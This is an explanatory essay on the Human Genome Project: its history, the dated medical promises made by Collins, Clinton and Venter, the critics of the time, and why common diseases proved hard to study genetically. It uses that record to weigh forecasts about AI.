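# The Human Genome Project's medical promises and biologists' distrust of AI forecasts

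## The genome project and the argument drawn from it

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and set out to read the human genome sequence, the order of the roughly three billion DNA letters in one copy of a person's genetic material. Scientists at 20 universities and research centres in six countries finished it early and under budget. In June 2000, with a first draft in hand, political and scientific leaders said the project would soon transform medicine. A decade later Francis Collins, the geneticist who had led the public project, wrote that the consequences for clinical medicine had so far been "modest", as Medical Xpress (2010) reported.

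Some biologists now bring up this history when they hear forecasts about artificial intelligence. They argue that respected scientists promised a real technical feat would quickly change the world, and that the feat succeeded but the change was slow, so similar promises about AI should be treated with some scepticism. Lorentzen and Jensen, in *Folds*, apply this argument to drug design, which they predict AI will not revolutionise. Prospect (2022) drew the same comparison for AlphaFold, DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

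Someone who argues this way can grant that the engineering will work, so an impressive AI system doesn't rebut the argument, just as an accurate genome sequence in 2003 didn't give a patient with diabetes a cure. How much to discount the promises made for AI, and which ones to discount, depends on why the genome project's medical benefits came late.

### Genes, variants and disease

DNA is a long molecule that stores information in four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Cells pack it into chromosomes. People normally have 23 pairs of chromosomes and inherit one of each pair from each parent. A gene is a stretch of DNA that does a particular job, and it can be from a few hundred to more than two million letters long, according to MedlinePlus' *Help Me Understand Genetics*, a primer from the US National Library of Medicine. About 20,000 human genes hold the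 instructions for making proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions.

More than 99 percent of the genome's letters are the same in everyone. A variant is a place where people differ, most often by a single letter. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian put the difference between two people at 0.1 percent in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*. In a genome of three billion letters, that leaves three million places to search for the cause of an illness.

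A single-gene disease, such as cystic fibrosis or sickle cell disease, comes mainly from a fault in one gene. Researchers can follow such a disease through families, see which piece of which chromosome the sick relatives share, and then search that piece for the fault. Before the genome project, this could take most of a decade. The White House's *President Clinton Announces The Completion Of The First Survey Of The Entire Human Genome* (2000) contrasted the nine-year search for the cystic fibrosis gene, which ended in 1989, with the nine days scientists took to map a gene for Parkinson's disease in 1997. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, since mapping a gene to a region is only a step towards identifying it. But the search for disease genes did speed up. Scientists knew of fewer than 100 human disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 by April 2003.

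Most people do not die of single-gene diseases. Heart disease, type 2 diabetes and the major mental illnesses are common complex diseases, which arise from many genetic variants of small effect together with environment and chance. Genetics Home Reference's *What are complex or multifactorial disorders?* also lists obesity. A person with many of the risk variants can stay healthy, and a person with few can fall ill.

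Geneticists often express a variant's effect on disease as a relative risk, which is the probability of disease in people who carry the variant divided by the probability in people who don't. If 10 percent of non-carriers develop a disease and 12 percent of carriers do, the relative risk is 12/10, or 1.2. A journalist could fairly call that a 20 percent higher risk. Yet 88 of every 100 carriers stay well, compared with 90 of every 100 non-carriers, and a doctor can do very little with a difference of two people in a hundred.

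Many genetic studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so in the same example the odds ratio is (12/88) ÷ (10/90), or about 1.23. Studies often use this measure because they recruit a group of patients and a group of healthy people. That fixes the number of sick people in advance, so the study can't measure how often the disease arises in carriers. The two measures are nearly equal for rare diseases, but the odds ratio overstates the risk for common ones, according to StatPearls, a medical reference work.

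Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences. A heritability of 0.7 means that genetic differences account for 70 percent of the variability in that population, in the environment it lives in, not that genes cause 70 percent of any one person's illness. The figure can change when the environment does. The classic way to estimate heritability is to compare twins. Identical twins have almost the same DNA, while fraternal twins share half of it on average, so if identical twins resemble each other in some trait more than fraternal twins do, genes probably play an important part.

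Researchers could make that comparison long before anyone could read a genome, and it gave them good reason to think that genes mattered in common diseases. But a heritability estimate doesn't identify the variants responsible or how many there are. It also doesn't show how easily the trait can be changed. MedlinePlus gives the example of hair colour, which is highly heritable but easy to change with dye. Conversely, researchers may know exactly which gene causes a disease and still have no treatment for it.

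### From a finding to a treatment

Even a correct idea about a disease has to be turned into a drug, and the drug has to go through clinical trials. Before testing the drug in people, the developer must apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with data from animals, including evidence on toxicity. In Phase 1, researchers mainly look for a suitable dose and watch for side effects. According to *Clinical Trials 101*, about 70 percent of drugs go on to Phase 2, in which up to several hundred patients take the drug for several months to two years. About a third of those drugs go on to Phase 3.

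Phase 3 trials are larger and longer, because rare or slow side effects only show up when many people take a drug for a long time. According to the FDA, 25 to 30 percent of drugs pass this phase. Multiplied together, the three rates imply that about six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 pass all three phases. Monitoring continues after approval in Phase 4, with several thousand patients.

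A genome sequence can help a company choose a better drug target, but it does not shorten the wait for tumours to recur in a clinical trial. Anyone who promised new treatments in 2000 was also making a promise, knowingly or not, about how quickly and how often drugs would get through trials.

### The project and its rival

In the late 1980s, many scientists thought that sequencing the human genome was impractical and feared that it would take money from other research. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences supported the idea anyway, and the American part of the project began in 1990 under the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. Its leaders told Congress they expected it to cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and to be finished by the end of 2005.

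Popular accounts now give that $3 billion as the price of "the genome," which is misleading. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* page, sequencing human DNA took only a small fraction of the money, which also covered studies of human disease, work on bacteria, yeast, worms, flies and mice, new laboratory technology, computing methods, and research on ethics and law.

The project first mapped landmarks along the chromosomes so that laboratories would know where each piece belonged, and for years it produced little human sequence. At its halfway point in 1998, it had sequenced about 3 percent of the genome, as Seachrist reported at the time. That May, the scientist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon to be Celera Genomics, that would sequence the genome in three years for $200 million. Smaglik, in *Privatizing the Human Genome?*, put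 the cost at $150 million to $300 million.

Celera skipped the mapping. Its "shotgun" method was to break the whole genome into random fragments, sequence the fragments, and then put them in order. The price looked like a humiliation for the public project, though it was never a like-for-like comparison. The $3 billion also paid for studies of disease and research on ethics and law, and Celera drew on many resources that the public project had already produced, as NHGRI's *1998* points out. (NHGRI is the National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American effort.)

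Still, the competition helped the public project. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* credits Celera with spurring a large increase in the project's resources. People also feared that a private firm would control the data. Celera planned commercial databases and quarterly data releases, while the public laboratories had agreed to release their data daily. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, the public side asked for more money and gave priority to a rough draft. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* reported that it had set a deadline of the end of 2001 for that draft. It finished well over a year early.

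The two teams announced their drafts together at the White House on June 26, 2000. By the count in NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, the public draft covered 90 percent of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps. The version that the consortium declared complete in April 2003 covered 92 percent and had fewer than 400 gaps. The sequence was also far more continuous, with the average letter in an unbroken stretch of about 27 million letters, up from about 82,000. The error rate was below one letter in 10,000. The project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars and finished two and a half years ahead of the original deadline, according to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003).

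The missing 8 percent took nearly two more decades to sequence. Much of it is repetitive DNA around the middles and ends of chromosomes. Sequencing machines read DNA in fragments, and a fragment shorter than the repeat it comes from could belong in many places. The finishing team solved this by combining two methods that read much longer fragments. According to NHGRI's *Researchers generate the first complete, gapless sequence of a human genome*, one method reads up to a million letters at a time with modest accuracy, and the other reads about 20,000 with almost no errors. In March 2022 the team published a sequence of 3.055 billion letters with no gaps in any chromosome except the Y. The complete Y sequence followed in August 2023, according to *Innovation focus in 2023*.

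The gaps in the 2003 sequence probably did not slow medicine much, because it already covered about 99 percent of the regions that contain genes. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, added nearly 200 million letters and found only 99 new candidates for protein-coding genes in them, for a total of 19,969. The complete version shows variants in several hundred medically relevant genes more accurately, but for most purposes researchers already had the sequence they needed in 2003 and could not yet interpret it.

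### Three kinds of forecast

People who talk about "the promises of the genome project" tend to group together three kinds of prediction that turned out very differently. Some were about tools, such as a full sequence by 2005 or a cheap way to read anyone's genome. Others were about understanding, for example that researchers would learn which genes contribute to diabetes and what those genes do. The rest were about outcomes for people, such as better drugs, earlier diagnosis and longer lives.

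Collins and colleagues, writing soon after the draft sequence, made three separate forecasts within a few pages. They expected scientists to finish the sequence by 2002. They reported optimism that researchers would begin to find genes for some of the most common illnesses within five to seven years. And they wrote that by 2020 new gene-based drugs would be coming on the market for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness. The sequence was necessary for much of what came later, but a forecast of medical outcomes also depends on the biology being simple enough to act on, drugs getting through trials, and doctors and health systems using them.

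The scientists involved acknowledged, at least on paper, that the sequence was only a beginning. The White House release of June 2000 called it "only the first step". NHGRI's 2003 plan pictured the future of the field as a house, with the finished project as its foundation and biology, health and society as separate floors above. *Lessons from the Human Genome Project* (Emmert-Streib, Dehmer and Yli-Harja, 2017) is much harsher. It describes the project's product as a general-purpose tool, "like a hammer", and gives the credit for anything later built with it to the people who built it. That seems too strict, since nobody spends $2.7 billion on a tool without some idea of what to use it for. But it does explain how the project can count as both a triumph and a disappointment.

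The sceptics of 1990 were wrong about the sequencing technology. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee that recommended the project, recalled that in 1988 its members weren't sure that even 99.9 percent accuracy was possible. The cost of sequencing has since fallen more than a million-fold (Ganguly, 2020, *NHGRI commemorates 20th anniversary of White House event announcing draft human genome*). So the record is a poor reason to doubt that engineers will build what they say they will. If it justifies discounting forecasts, the discount should apply mainly to claims that a working tool will change people's lives.

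AI forecasts fall into the same three categories. A prediction that a system will soon outperform chemists at predicting how a molecule binds to a protein is a tool forecast. A prediction that the system will reveal what causes Alzheimer's disease is a forecast of understanding, and a prediction that fewer people will have Alzheimer's in ten years is a forecast of outcomes.

Forecasters use the outcomes of a set of past cases, called a reference class, to estimate how likely a new claim is to come true. Anyone who cites the genome project against AI puts both in one class, perhaps "technical feats whose builders promised quick benefits". A new drug that has to go through Phase 3 trials fits that class more obviously than a program that writes other programs.

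## What was promised between 1985 and 2001

Biologists' first forecasts about the genome project were mostly gloomy. In May 1985 the biologist Robert Sinsheimer brought a handful of scientists to Santa Cruz, California, to discuss reading the whole human genome. According to MIT Technology Review's *Botstein's Caveat* (2000), everyone at first thought the idea was ridiculous. Collins recalled in PBS NewsHour's *Genome Unraveled* (2000) that some people called the project's backers dreamers and others called them nuts. By 2000, leading geneticists were telling the public to expect a revolution in medicine.

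### The opposition of 1985 to 1990

According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Failing to imagine the consequences of the Human Genome Project*, opponents mainly complained that the project would cost too much, that the technology might not be good enough, and that nobody would be able to interpret or use the data. Biologists also disliked sequencing, which they regarded as factory work with no room for creativity. The National Institutes of Health joined reluctantly, once the Department of Energy looked ready to take over the project.

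The technical complaint was reasonable at the time, because much of the machinery later used for sequencing didn't exist yet, but it turned out to be wrong. Leroy Hood, then at Caltech, left Santa Cruz convinced that automatic sequencing machines had a future. Michael Hunkapiller, who had worked in Hood's laboratory, went on to design the machines that both Celera and the public project used. The complaint about cost was wrong in the sense that the project came in under budget. Nobody can settle whether the same money would have done more good elsewhere in biology.

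Some critics expected the data to be useless because much of the genome probably did nothing and scientists lacked the knowledge and software to interpret the rest. Washington University in St. Louis answers that these critics saw the sequence only as a dataset to interpret, when it became a foundation for new methods. Its examples include studies of ancient DNA, gene therapies that use the editing tool CRISPR, and genome-wide association studies, which compare hundreds of thousands or more genetic variants between people with and without a trait. The university has a stake in the verdict because it ran one of the project's large sequencing centres. It would be hard to show that none of these things would exist without the sequence, but the critics who expected useless data were plainly wrong.

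David Botstein, a geneticist then at MIT, raised a narrower objection at Santa Cruz that held up much better. He argued that having the human sequence alone would be like having a full set of Egyptian hieroglyphics and no Rosetta Stone. Scientists would need to compare the human genome with those of other species, especially the mouse. Evolution tends to preserve the stretches of DNA that code for proteins or control genes, so a stretch that mice and humans share probably does something important.

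Botstein had doubts about the project but never thought the sequence worthless, and he later joined the panel that planned it. The panel decided to start with simpler organisms, and Botstein led the work on yeast. At a White House press briefing in June 2000, Venter told reporters that having one genome was important but "not all that useful" without others to compare it with. Collins said he completely agreed.

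### John's check-up in 2010

Collins (1999) made the most concrete of the medical promises in *Shattuck Lecture*, a talk to the Massachusetts Medical Society that the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed. He thought many doctors were puzzled about how genetics would affect their daily work, so he described a hypothetical appointment in 2010.

The patient, John, is a 23-year-old graduate who has smoked a pack of cigarettes a day for six years. A medical examination for a job found that he has high cholesterol, at 255 milligrams per decilitre. His father's family has a strong history of heart attacks, and his father died at 48. John agrees to 15 genetic tests for illnesses that doctors know how to prevent, and turns down 10 for illnesses that they don't know how to prevent. A laboratory tests a swab from his cheek and returns the results in a week.

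For each illness, Collins gave John's lifetime risk and his risk relative to the general population. The last column shows the average person's lifetime risk implied by the scenario, calculated by dividing John's lifetime risk by his relative risk.

| Condition | Genes involved | Relative risk | John's lifetime risk | Implied average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | HPC1, HPC2, HPC3 | 0.4 | 7% | about 18% |
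| Alzheimer's disease | APOE, FAD3, XAD | 0.3 | 10% | about 33% |
| Coronary artery disease | APOB, CETP | 2.5 | 70% | 28% |
| Colon cancer | FCC4, APC | 4 | 23% | about 6% |
| Lung cancer | NAT2 | 6 | 40% | about 7% |

John's doctor prescribes preventive drugs chosen to suit his genes, and they bring his cholesterol and his risk of coronary disease down to normal. He will have a colonoscopy every year from the age of 45. The lung cancer result frightens him into joining a support group for smokers at high genetic risk, and he quits smoking.

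A doctor can do a lot with numbers like these, such as a patient's 40 percent chance of lung cancer. But the scenario depends on a few genes having large effects, and Collins listed only one gene, NAT2, beside the sixfold risk. If each variant had a relative risk of 1.2 and the risks multiplied, a person would need about ten of them to reach a sixfold risk (1.2¹⁰ is roughly 6.2). Most of the variants that researchers later linked to common diseases have relative risks much nearer 1.2 than 6. Collins also made up three of the eleven genes in the table (FAD3, XAD and FCC4) as stand-ins for genes he expected someone to find.

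It's also unclear how much the tests add. A doctor in 1999 would have known about John's cholesterol, his smoking and his father's early death, and would have told him to stop smoking without a DNA test. Collins argued that seeing his own genetic data would bring John to a "teachable moment" when he'd be ready to change his habits, but cited no study to support this psychological claim.

He had somewhat more evidence for what he said about drugs. Pharmacogenomics, which uses a person's genetic variants to choose a drug or its dose, already had a few promising results. In one study, the cholesterol drug pravastatin slowed coronary disease in men with a particular variant of CETP, one of the two genes listed beside John's heart risk. Researchers had also found that Alzheimer's patients with a certain form of APOE were less likely to benefit from the drug tacrine.

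Collins included serious caveats in the lecture, calling it "a formidable task" to tease out the genetics of common diseases. Most successes until then had come from unusual families in which a disease was strongly inherited, such as those with faults in the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. The methods that worked for those families were poorly suited to finding variants with weak effects, which together account for more illness. To find those, Collins wanted a dense catalogue of single-letter variants. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a known variant can act as a marker for an unknown one nearby. Researchers could then compare markers across large populations without tracing families.

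Collins himself described a case that undercut his scenario, hereditary haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron. It affects about one in 300 people of northern European descent, only a few mutations cause it, and patients who have blood removed regularly can live a normal lifespan. These features make it otherwise ideal for screening, but some people with the faulty gene never show any sign of illness, others suffer severe organ damage, and a test couldn't distinguish between them. Collins concluded that researchers had to explain the difference before anyone considered testing whole populations. Prediction was unlikely to be easier for diseases involving many unknown genes.

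Under a diagram of the steps from gene to treatment, Collins wrote that the "real payoff" would be new gene and drug therapies, which would generally need "many more years of intensive research". That fits John's story only if John's pills are existing drugs that a test has matched to him. Collins didn't predict that genetics would supply new cures by 2010, though a hurried reader could easily think he did. He added two more conditions. The law would have to protect people from misuse of their genetic data, and family doctors would have to learn genetics, which most had never studied for even an hour.

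### The White House, June 26, 2000

The language was grander when the two sequencing teams announced their drafts. In the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)* (2000), Bill Clinton predicted that genome science would transform the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". He expected doctors to become increasingly able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer by attacking their genetic causes. He said it was now "conceivable" that our children's children would know cancer "only as a constellation of stars".

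Clinton hedged a little, calling the achievement "only a starting point", and he set no dates. Two of his wilder claims were jokes. He told Blair that the life expectancy of Blair's baby son had just gone up by about 25 years, and he talked of a time when "we're all living to be 150". The official text, *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2000), records laughter after both. Blair was serious when he said that the implications would far surpass those of antibiotics, a remark that appears in a fuller White House transcript (2000).

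Clinton had a real example. Patients with some leukaemias and breast cancers were already trying drugs that precisely targeted faulty genes and cancer cells. The leukaemia drug was probably STI-571, later sold as Gleevec, which was producing dramatic results in early trials. But it treats a cancer whose central cause is one abnormal gene, formed when pieces of two chromosomes fuse. Biologists had identified that gene in the 1980s, before the genome project began. The drug was good evidence that knowing the cause of a disease can lead to a treatment, but it gave little reason to expect the same for diabetes, which has no single cause of this kind.

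Venter went further than Clinton on cancer. He said that about 2,000 Americans died of it every day and that the genome work had created "at least the potential" to bring that number to zero "during our lifetimes". He said this depended on continued public money for basic research and on companies turning discoveries into medicines. The hedge makes the claim almost impossible to refute, since a potential can go unrealised indefinitely, and people soon forget hedges of this kind.

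Collins's speech was more sober. The day before, he had attended the funeral of his sister-in-law, who had died of breast cancer, and he said the promise of the genome had come just too late for her. He described the day as perhaps "the end of the beginning" and said that the real reason for the work, better medicine, still lay ahead.

Within the hour, at the press briefing, a reporter asked when the breakthroughs Clinton had described might start to arrive. Venter now sounded much more cautious. He hoped to see some results in the next few years, but said it was impossible to predict which diseases would see progress first. The ones "we care about the most" could take longer, because scientists would have to understand how 50,000 or so genes work together.

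Collins gave dates for his predictions. Within ten years, he said, anyone might be able to learn their genetic risks for common illnesses such as diabetes, hypertension and heart disease. He expected "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" to follow, "perhaps in another 15 or 20 years". "Another" could mean as late as 2030, but in his next sentence he spoke of the therapies in use "15 or 20 years from now", which means 2015 to 2020. "So count on this happening," he told the reporters, then added that it would take a great deal of hard work, research and funding.

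### Dates for 2010, 2020 and beyond

Collins was unusually willing to date his forecasts, and did so in several places. In *Genomics and the Future*, a magazine article published six months before the announcement, Collins and Jegalian (1999) forecast that genetic tests would routinely predict people's susceptibility to disease within a decade. Between 2010 and 2020, gene therapy, which adds a working copy of a gene to a patient's cells, would become a common treatment for at least a small set of conditions. Within 20 years, potent drugs would treat diabetes and high blood pressure without significant side effects. By 2050, the average life span would reach 90 to 95. They also made a forecast about scientific tools, expecting scientists to be able to predict a protein's shape from its sequence by 2050, which AlphaFold achieved some three decades early.

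Ma and Zemmel (2000) predicted in *Healthcare Quarterly* that within a decade genetic tests would show who would respond well to a drug, who would barely respond and who would suffer bad reactions. They warned that scientists would first need much more genetic data.

The best-known forecast appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in February 2001. In the abstract of *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) wrote that genetic prediction of disease risk and drug response would reach the medical mainstream "in the next decade or so". They expected designer drugs, aimed at the molecular pathways that disease disrupts, to follow "soon after".

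Collins and colleagues gave calendar years for the predictions in the version they adapted for the genome institute's website. By 2010, predictive tests were "likely" to be available for many common conditions. People at high risk of colon cancer, for example, could have frequent colonoscopies, which would prevent many early deaths. By 2020, doctors would have the new drugs for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness, and would routinely use genetic tests to predict how patients would respond to many medicines. Laboratories would probably examine every tumour for faulty genes, and doctors would choose the treatment accordingly. Collins and colleagues gave gene therapy less prominence than it had in the 1999 article, and wrote that researchers had gone back to basic scientific questions after a run of disappointments.

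The same version also contains an assumption that made these dates look much more plausible. Researchers expected five to ten genes, "and perhaps more", to be involved in diabetes, each raising the risk slightly. If ten genes carried most of the inherited risk, a laboratory could test for all of them cheaply, and a drug company could investigate each one as a possible target. Researchers have since found hundreds of places in the genome that affect the risk of type 2 diabetes. "Perhaps more" literally includes hundreds, but a research programme for hundreds of genes would be planned differently from one for ten.

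Two weeks after the *JAMA* article, Collins spoke at Harvard Medical School. According to Harvard Magazine, he predicted that scientists would understand the genetic basis of most diseases by 2010, a far bigger claim than predicting a set of useful tests. He also said that "comprehensive, genomics-based health care" might arrive by 2030. In the 1999 article, he and Jegalian had expected it to be normal in the United States within 50 years, so the date had moved up by about two decades in fourteen months, though he now said only that it might happen. Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions* reported a similar shift for longevity, with Collins predicting an average life span of 90 by 2030.

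Collins also made more cautious predictions. *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010) reproduces a slide of his old forecasts for 2010. He predicted tests for the risk of a dozen conditions, ways to reduce the risk for several of them, and many family doctors beginning to practise genetic medicine. He also predicted wide use of genetic tests on embryos, an American ban on genetic discrimination, and continued unequal access to these advances. The slide omits cures and the Harvard prediction about understanding most diseases, so judging Collins by it alone would test only his safest claims.

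One of the deadlines soon moved. In the adapted *JAMA* article, researchers hoped to begin finding genes for some of the most common illnesses in five to seven years, or by about 2006 to 2008. In *A Brief Primer on Genetic Testing*, from January 2003, Collins (2003) again gave five to seven years, which now meant 2008 to 2010. He also made a stronger claim, that he thought researchers were likely to uncover the major genetic factors in diabetes, heart disease, Alzheimer's, cancer and mental illness in that time.

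The table sets out the main medical promises.

| Claim | Speaker | Date due | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient learns his genetic risks for major illnesses and gets preventive drugs fitted to his genes | Collins, Shattuck Lecture, 1999 | 2010 | Hypothetical case; new therapies need "many more years" |
| Gene therapy is a common treatment | Collins and Jegalian, 1999 | 2010 to 2020 | At least for "a small set of conditions" |
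| Designer drugs treat diabetes and high blood pressure without significant side effects | Collins and Jegalian, 1999 | About 2019 | None |
| Average life span reaches 90 to 95 | Collins and Jegalian, 1999 | 2050 | Access to the advances will be very unequal |
| Tests show who will respond to a drug | Ma and Zemmel, 2000 | About 2010 | Much more genetic data needed |
| Genome science revolutionises medicine for most or all diseases | Clinton at the White House, 2000 | None | "Only a starting point" |
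| Cancer deaths fall to zero | Venter at the White House, 2000 | "During our lifetimes" | A potential; needs public funding and industry |
| Anyone can learn their genetic risks for common illnesses | Collins at the White House briefing, 2000 | 2010 | A potential; needs legal protections |
| A complete transformation of treatment | Collins at the White House briefing, 2000 | 2015 to 2020 | "Perhaps"; needs work and funding |
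| Prediction of disease risk and drug response reaches mainstream medicine | Collins and McKusick, 2001 | About 2011 | "Or so" |
| Predictive tests for many common conditions | Collins and colleagues | 2010 | "Likely" |
| Designer drugs for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness come on the market | Collins and colleagues | 2020 | Described as a "hopeful" projection |
| Every tumour gets a molecular fingerprint that guides treatment | Collins and colleagues | 2020 | "Likely" |
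| Scientists understand the genetic basis of most diseases | Collins at Harvard, in Harvard Magazine, 2001 | 2010 | None reported |

The most famous promises, Clinton's and Venter's, are the hardest to judge because they had no date or a very distant one. The dated promises came mainly from Collins, who was running the public project. The claim that "scientists" predicted a medical revolution by 2010 is based largely on a few years of his talks and articles, most of which promised tests by 2010 and new drugs around 2020.

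### Dissent before 2002

Many doctors and scientists disagreed at the time. In February 2000, Wulfsberg wrote in *The Impact of Genetic Testing on Primary Care* that the use of genetics in family medicine had barely changed during a decade of "rising cacophony" about how the genome project would revolutionise the field. Part of his explanation was that geneticists had drawn their optimism from early successes in screening newborns and prospective parents. Those programmes look for single-gene diseases. A test result can be close to a diagnosis for these diseases, but not for common ones.

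Neil Holtzman, a professor of paediatrics and health policy at Johns Hopkins, wrote an editorial about that article. He had chaired the Task Force on Genetic Testing, which a working group of the genome project had set up. He wrote in *Genetic Testing* that understanding what makes patients unique, including their social environment, was more likely to improve their health than the drugs doctors prescribe.

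In July 2000, less than three weeks after the White House ceremony, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published "Will Genetics Revolutionize Medicine?" by Holtzman and the psychologist Theresa Marteau. They argued that genetic information is useful only in extremely rare disorders, in which anyone with the variant will get the disease. They expected it to have limited value in predicting, preventing or treating cancer, diabetes and other illnesses with many causes.

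Holtzman and Marteau's argument was strong on prediction, and Collins's own haemochromatosis example supports it. It was weaker on treatment, because a variant can be useless for predicting who will fall ill and still point to a good drug target. Suppose a variant slightly lowers the activity of some protein and slightly lowers the risk of heart disease. A drug that blocks the protein almost completely might lower the risk a lot. Collins made a version of this point in Global Agenda (2003), writing that each variant linked to a disease would point towards a critical pathway, often one that nobody had suspected.

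The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took a position in between. In a reply to the Shattuck Lecture, its staff called John's story optimistic because it assumed that the necessary data would exist by 2010, while hardly anyone was paying for the studies that could supply them. This was a good practical objection, because nobody can tell John that his lifetime risk of colon cancer is 23 percent just by sequencing more DNA. Someone has to follow large numbers of people with the same variants and count the cancers. In its *Public Health Perspective Series* (December 2000), the office answered Holtzman and Marteau's question with "Yes, but", and asked for careful planning and more research first.

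In the same month as the White House event, the British geneticist Steve Jones wrote a report for policymakers, *Genetics in Medicine: Real Promises, Unreal Expectations* (Jones, 2000). Its chapter headings included "Hubris versus Realism" and "DNA Is Simple, But Illness Is Complicated". In September, a column in MIT Technology Review accepted that the genome project would revolutionise medicine but asked when. It pointed to sickle-cell anaemia, whose exact molecular cause scientists had known for decades without finding a cure. On the day of the announcement, Botstein had told the columnist, "We've flown around the moon," but said nobody had landed on it or collected anything yet.

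The disappointment that followed was foreseeable. Before the draft sequence was published, several experts had pointed out that genetic variants would predict common diseases poorly, that the population studies needed didn't exist, and that knowing the cause of a disease is a long way from curing it. A policymaker who had read Jones, or Holtzman and Marteau, would have had a fairly accurate picture of the next ten years.

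### Who gained from large promises

The optimists had the president, the prime minister and the television coverage on their side, partly because many people stood to gain from optimism. The public project depended on government money. In his speech, Venter thanked the president and Congress for the largest funding increases basic science had received, and he and Collins both told their audiences that the cures would require more money. (The increases also suggest that the critics of the 1980s had worried too much about the genome project taking funding from the rest of biology.) *Will Precision Medicine Lead to a Healthier Population?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the project encouraged genomics researchers to see themselves as transforming all of medical research and to promise equally transformative benefits for health.

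By 1995 an expert panel at the National Institutes of Health had already found that researchers had "oversold" gene therapy, according to a Michael J. Fox Foundation article on scientists' predictions. The article lists funding, influence and publication in prominent journals as the rewards for bold predictions.

Celera needed to earn a return for its investors. Venter said that the company that made the sequencing machines had put more than $1 billion into Celera and into developing the machines. He told reporters that Celera planned to make its money by helping others to understand the genome, and that its partners included Pfizer, Novartis and Amgen. Celera had filed for about two dozen gene patents, all on genes that its partners considered essential to developing new treatments. This business depended on drug companies believing that the genome would lead to drugs reasonably soon. According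 to Collins and colleagues, most pharmaceutical companies expected genomics to produce the majority of their future drugs.

The ceremony resulted from a truce. Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy had invited Collins and Venter to his house for a series of secret meetings, where they agreed to announce together. Neither team had published its results, and Collins wrote in 2010 that this had left him "somewhat embarrassed". Because there was no paper to examine, the news that day was mostly about what the genome would do for medicine.

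Some journalists then added promises of their own. On the evening of the announcement, PBS NewsHour told viewers that genetic discoveries might yield at least 10,000 new drugs in the years ahead, citing only "some estimates". The FDA was approving a few dozen entirely new drugs a year, and approving 10,000 at that rate would take a couple of centuries.

The critics had interests too. The CDC's genomics office complained that nobody was funding population studies, which it was an obvious candidate to run. Money also doesn't explain everything the optimists said. Collins told reporters that he went into genomics because, as a physician, he was frustrated that he understood diseases too poorly to offer his patients much.

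## Why common diseases did not yield, 2001 to 2010

The human genome sequence is a reference copy that scientists assembled from the DNA of a few anonymous donors. It can't show why one person gets diabetes and another doesn't, because that depends partly on how their genomes differ. To get from the sequence to a cure, researchers had to find the variants that raise the risk of a disease, work out which gene each variant affects and in which cells, and then find a drug that safely corrects the fault. Most common diseases involve hundreds or thousands of variants, nearly all with tiny effects, but Collins's dates depended on the number being manageable. Researchers also had no good way of finding the variants until about 2005.

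### Guessing at genes

In the early 2000s, a researcher looking for the genes behind diabetes would often start with a guess. She might pick a gene that acts on insulin, read one or two of its variants in a few hundred patients and a few hundred healthy people, and publish a paper if one version was more common in the patients. When other laboratories repeated these candidate-gene studies, the link often disappeared. Manolio, Collins and colleagues (2009), in *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases*, pointed to small samples and to guesses that rested on an imperfect understanding of the biology. (The second author is the same Francis Collins.)

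A short calculation shows how badly this could go. It needs three numbers. The prior odds are the odds, before the study, that the variant really affects the disease. The power is the study's chance of detecting a real effect. The significance threshold is the chance that a variant with no effect will pass the test anyway. Then:

odds that a positive result is true = prior odds × power ÷ threshold

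Suppose that one guess in a hundred about which gene affects a disease is right, which is probably generous, and that a small study has a 20 percent chance of detecting a weak effect. Most fields use a significance threshold of 0.05. The odds that a positive result is real are then 1/100 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 0.04, or 25 to 1 against, so journals could publish 25 false associations for every real one even if nobody cheated.

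A few guesses about which genes mattered held up in study after study, including PPARG and KCNJ11 for type 2 diabetes. But nobody could have picked them out in advance from the many that failed. Tracing a disease through families didn't solve this problem, because it usually missed variants with weak effects.

### Testing the whole genome at once

In a genome-wide association study, or GWAS, researchers collect DNA from a large group of patients and a large group of people without the disease. They use a chip to read several hundred thousand variants in each person, without first guessing which ones matter. For each variant, they compare how often each DNA letter occurs in the two groups and calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference that large. They then retest the strongest results in new groups of people.

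The chip uses known variants as markers for their neighbours, a shortcut that Collins described in 1999. *Child Development and Molecular Genetics* reports that with a million well-chosen variants, each one predicts its neighbour so well that reading the variants in between adds little. However, a strong result usually comes from a marker, not from the variant that affects the disease.

Testing so many variants requires a very strict significance threshold. With 500,000 variants and the usual threshold of 0.05, a study of a disease with no genetic basis would produce about 25,000 false positives. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a group of British research teams that ran the most influential of the early studies, set its threshold at 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million.

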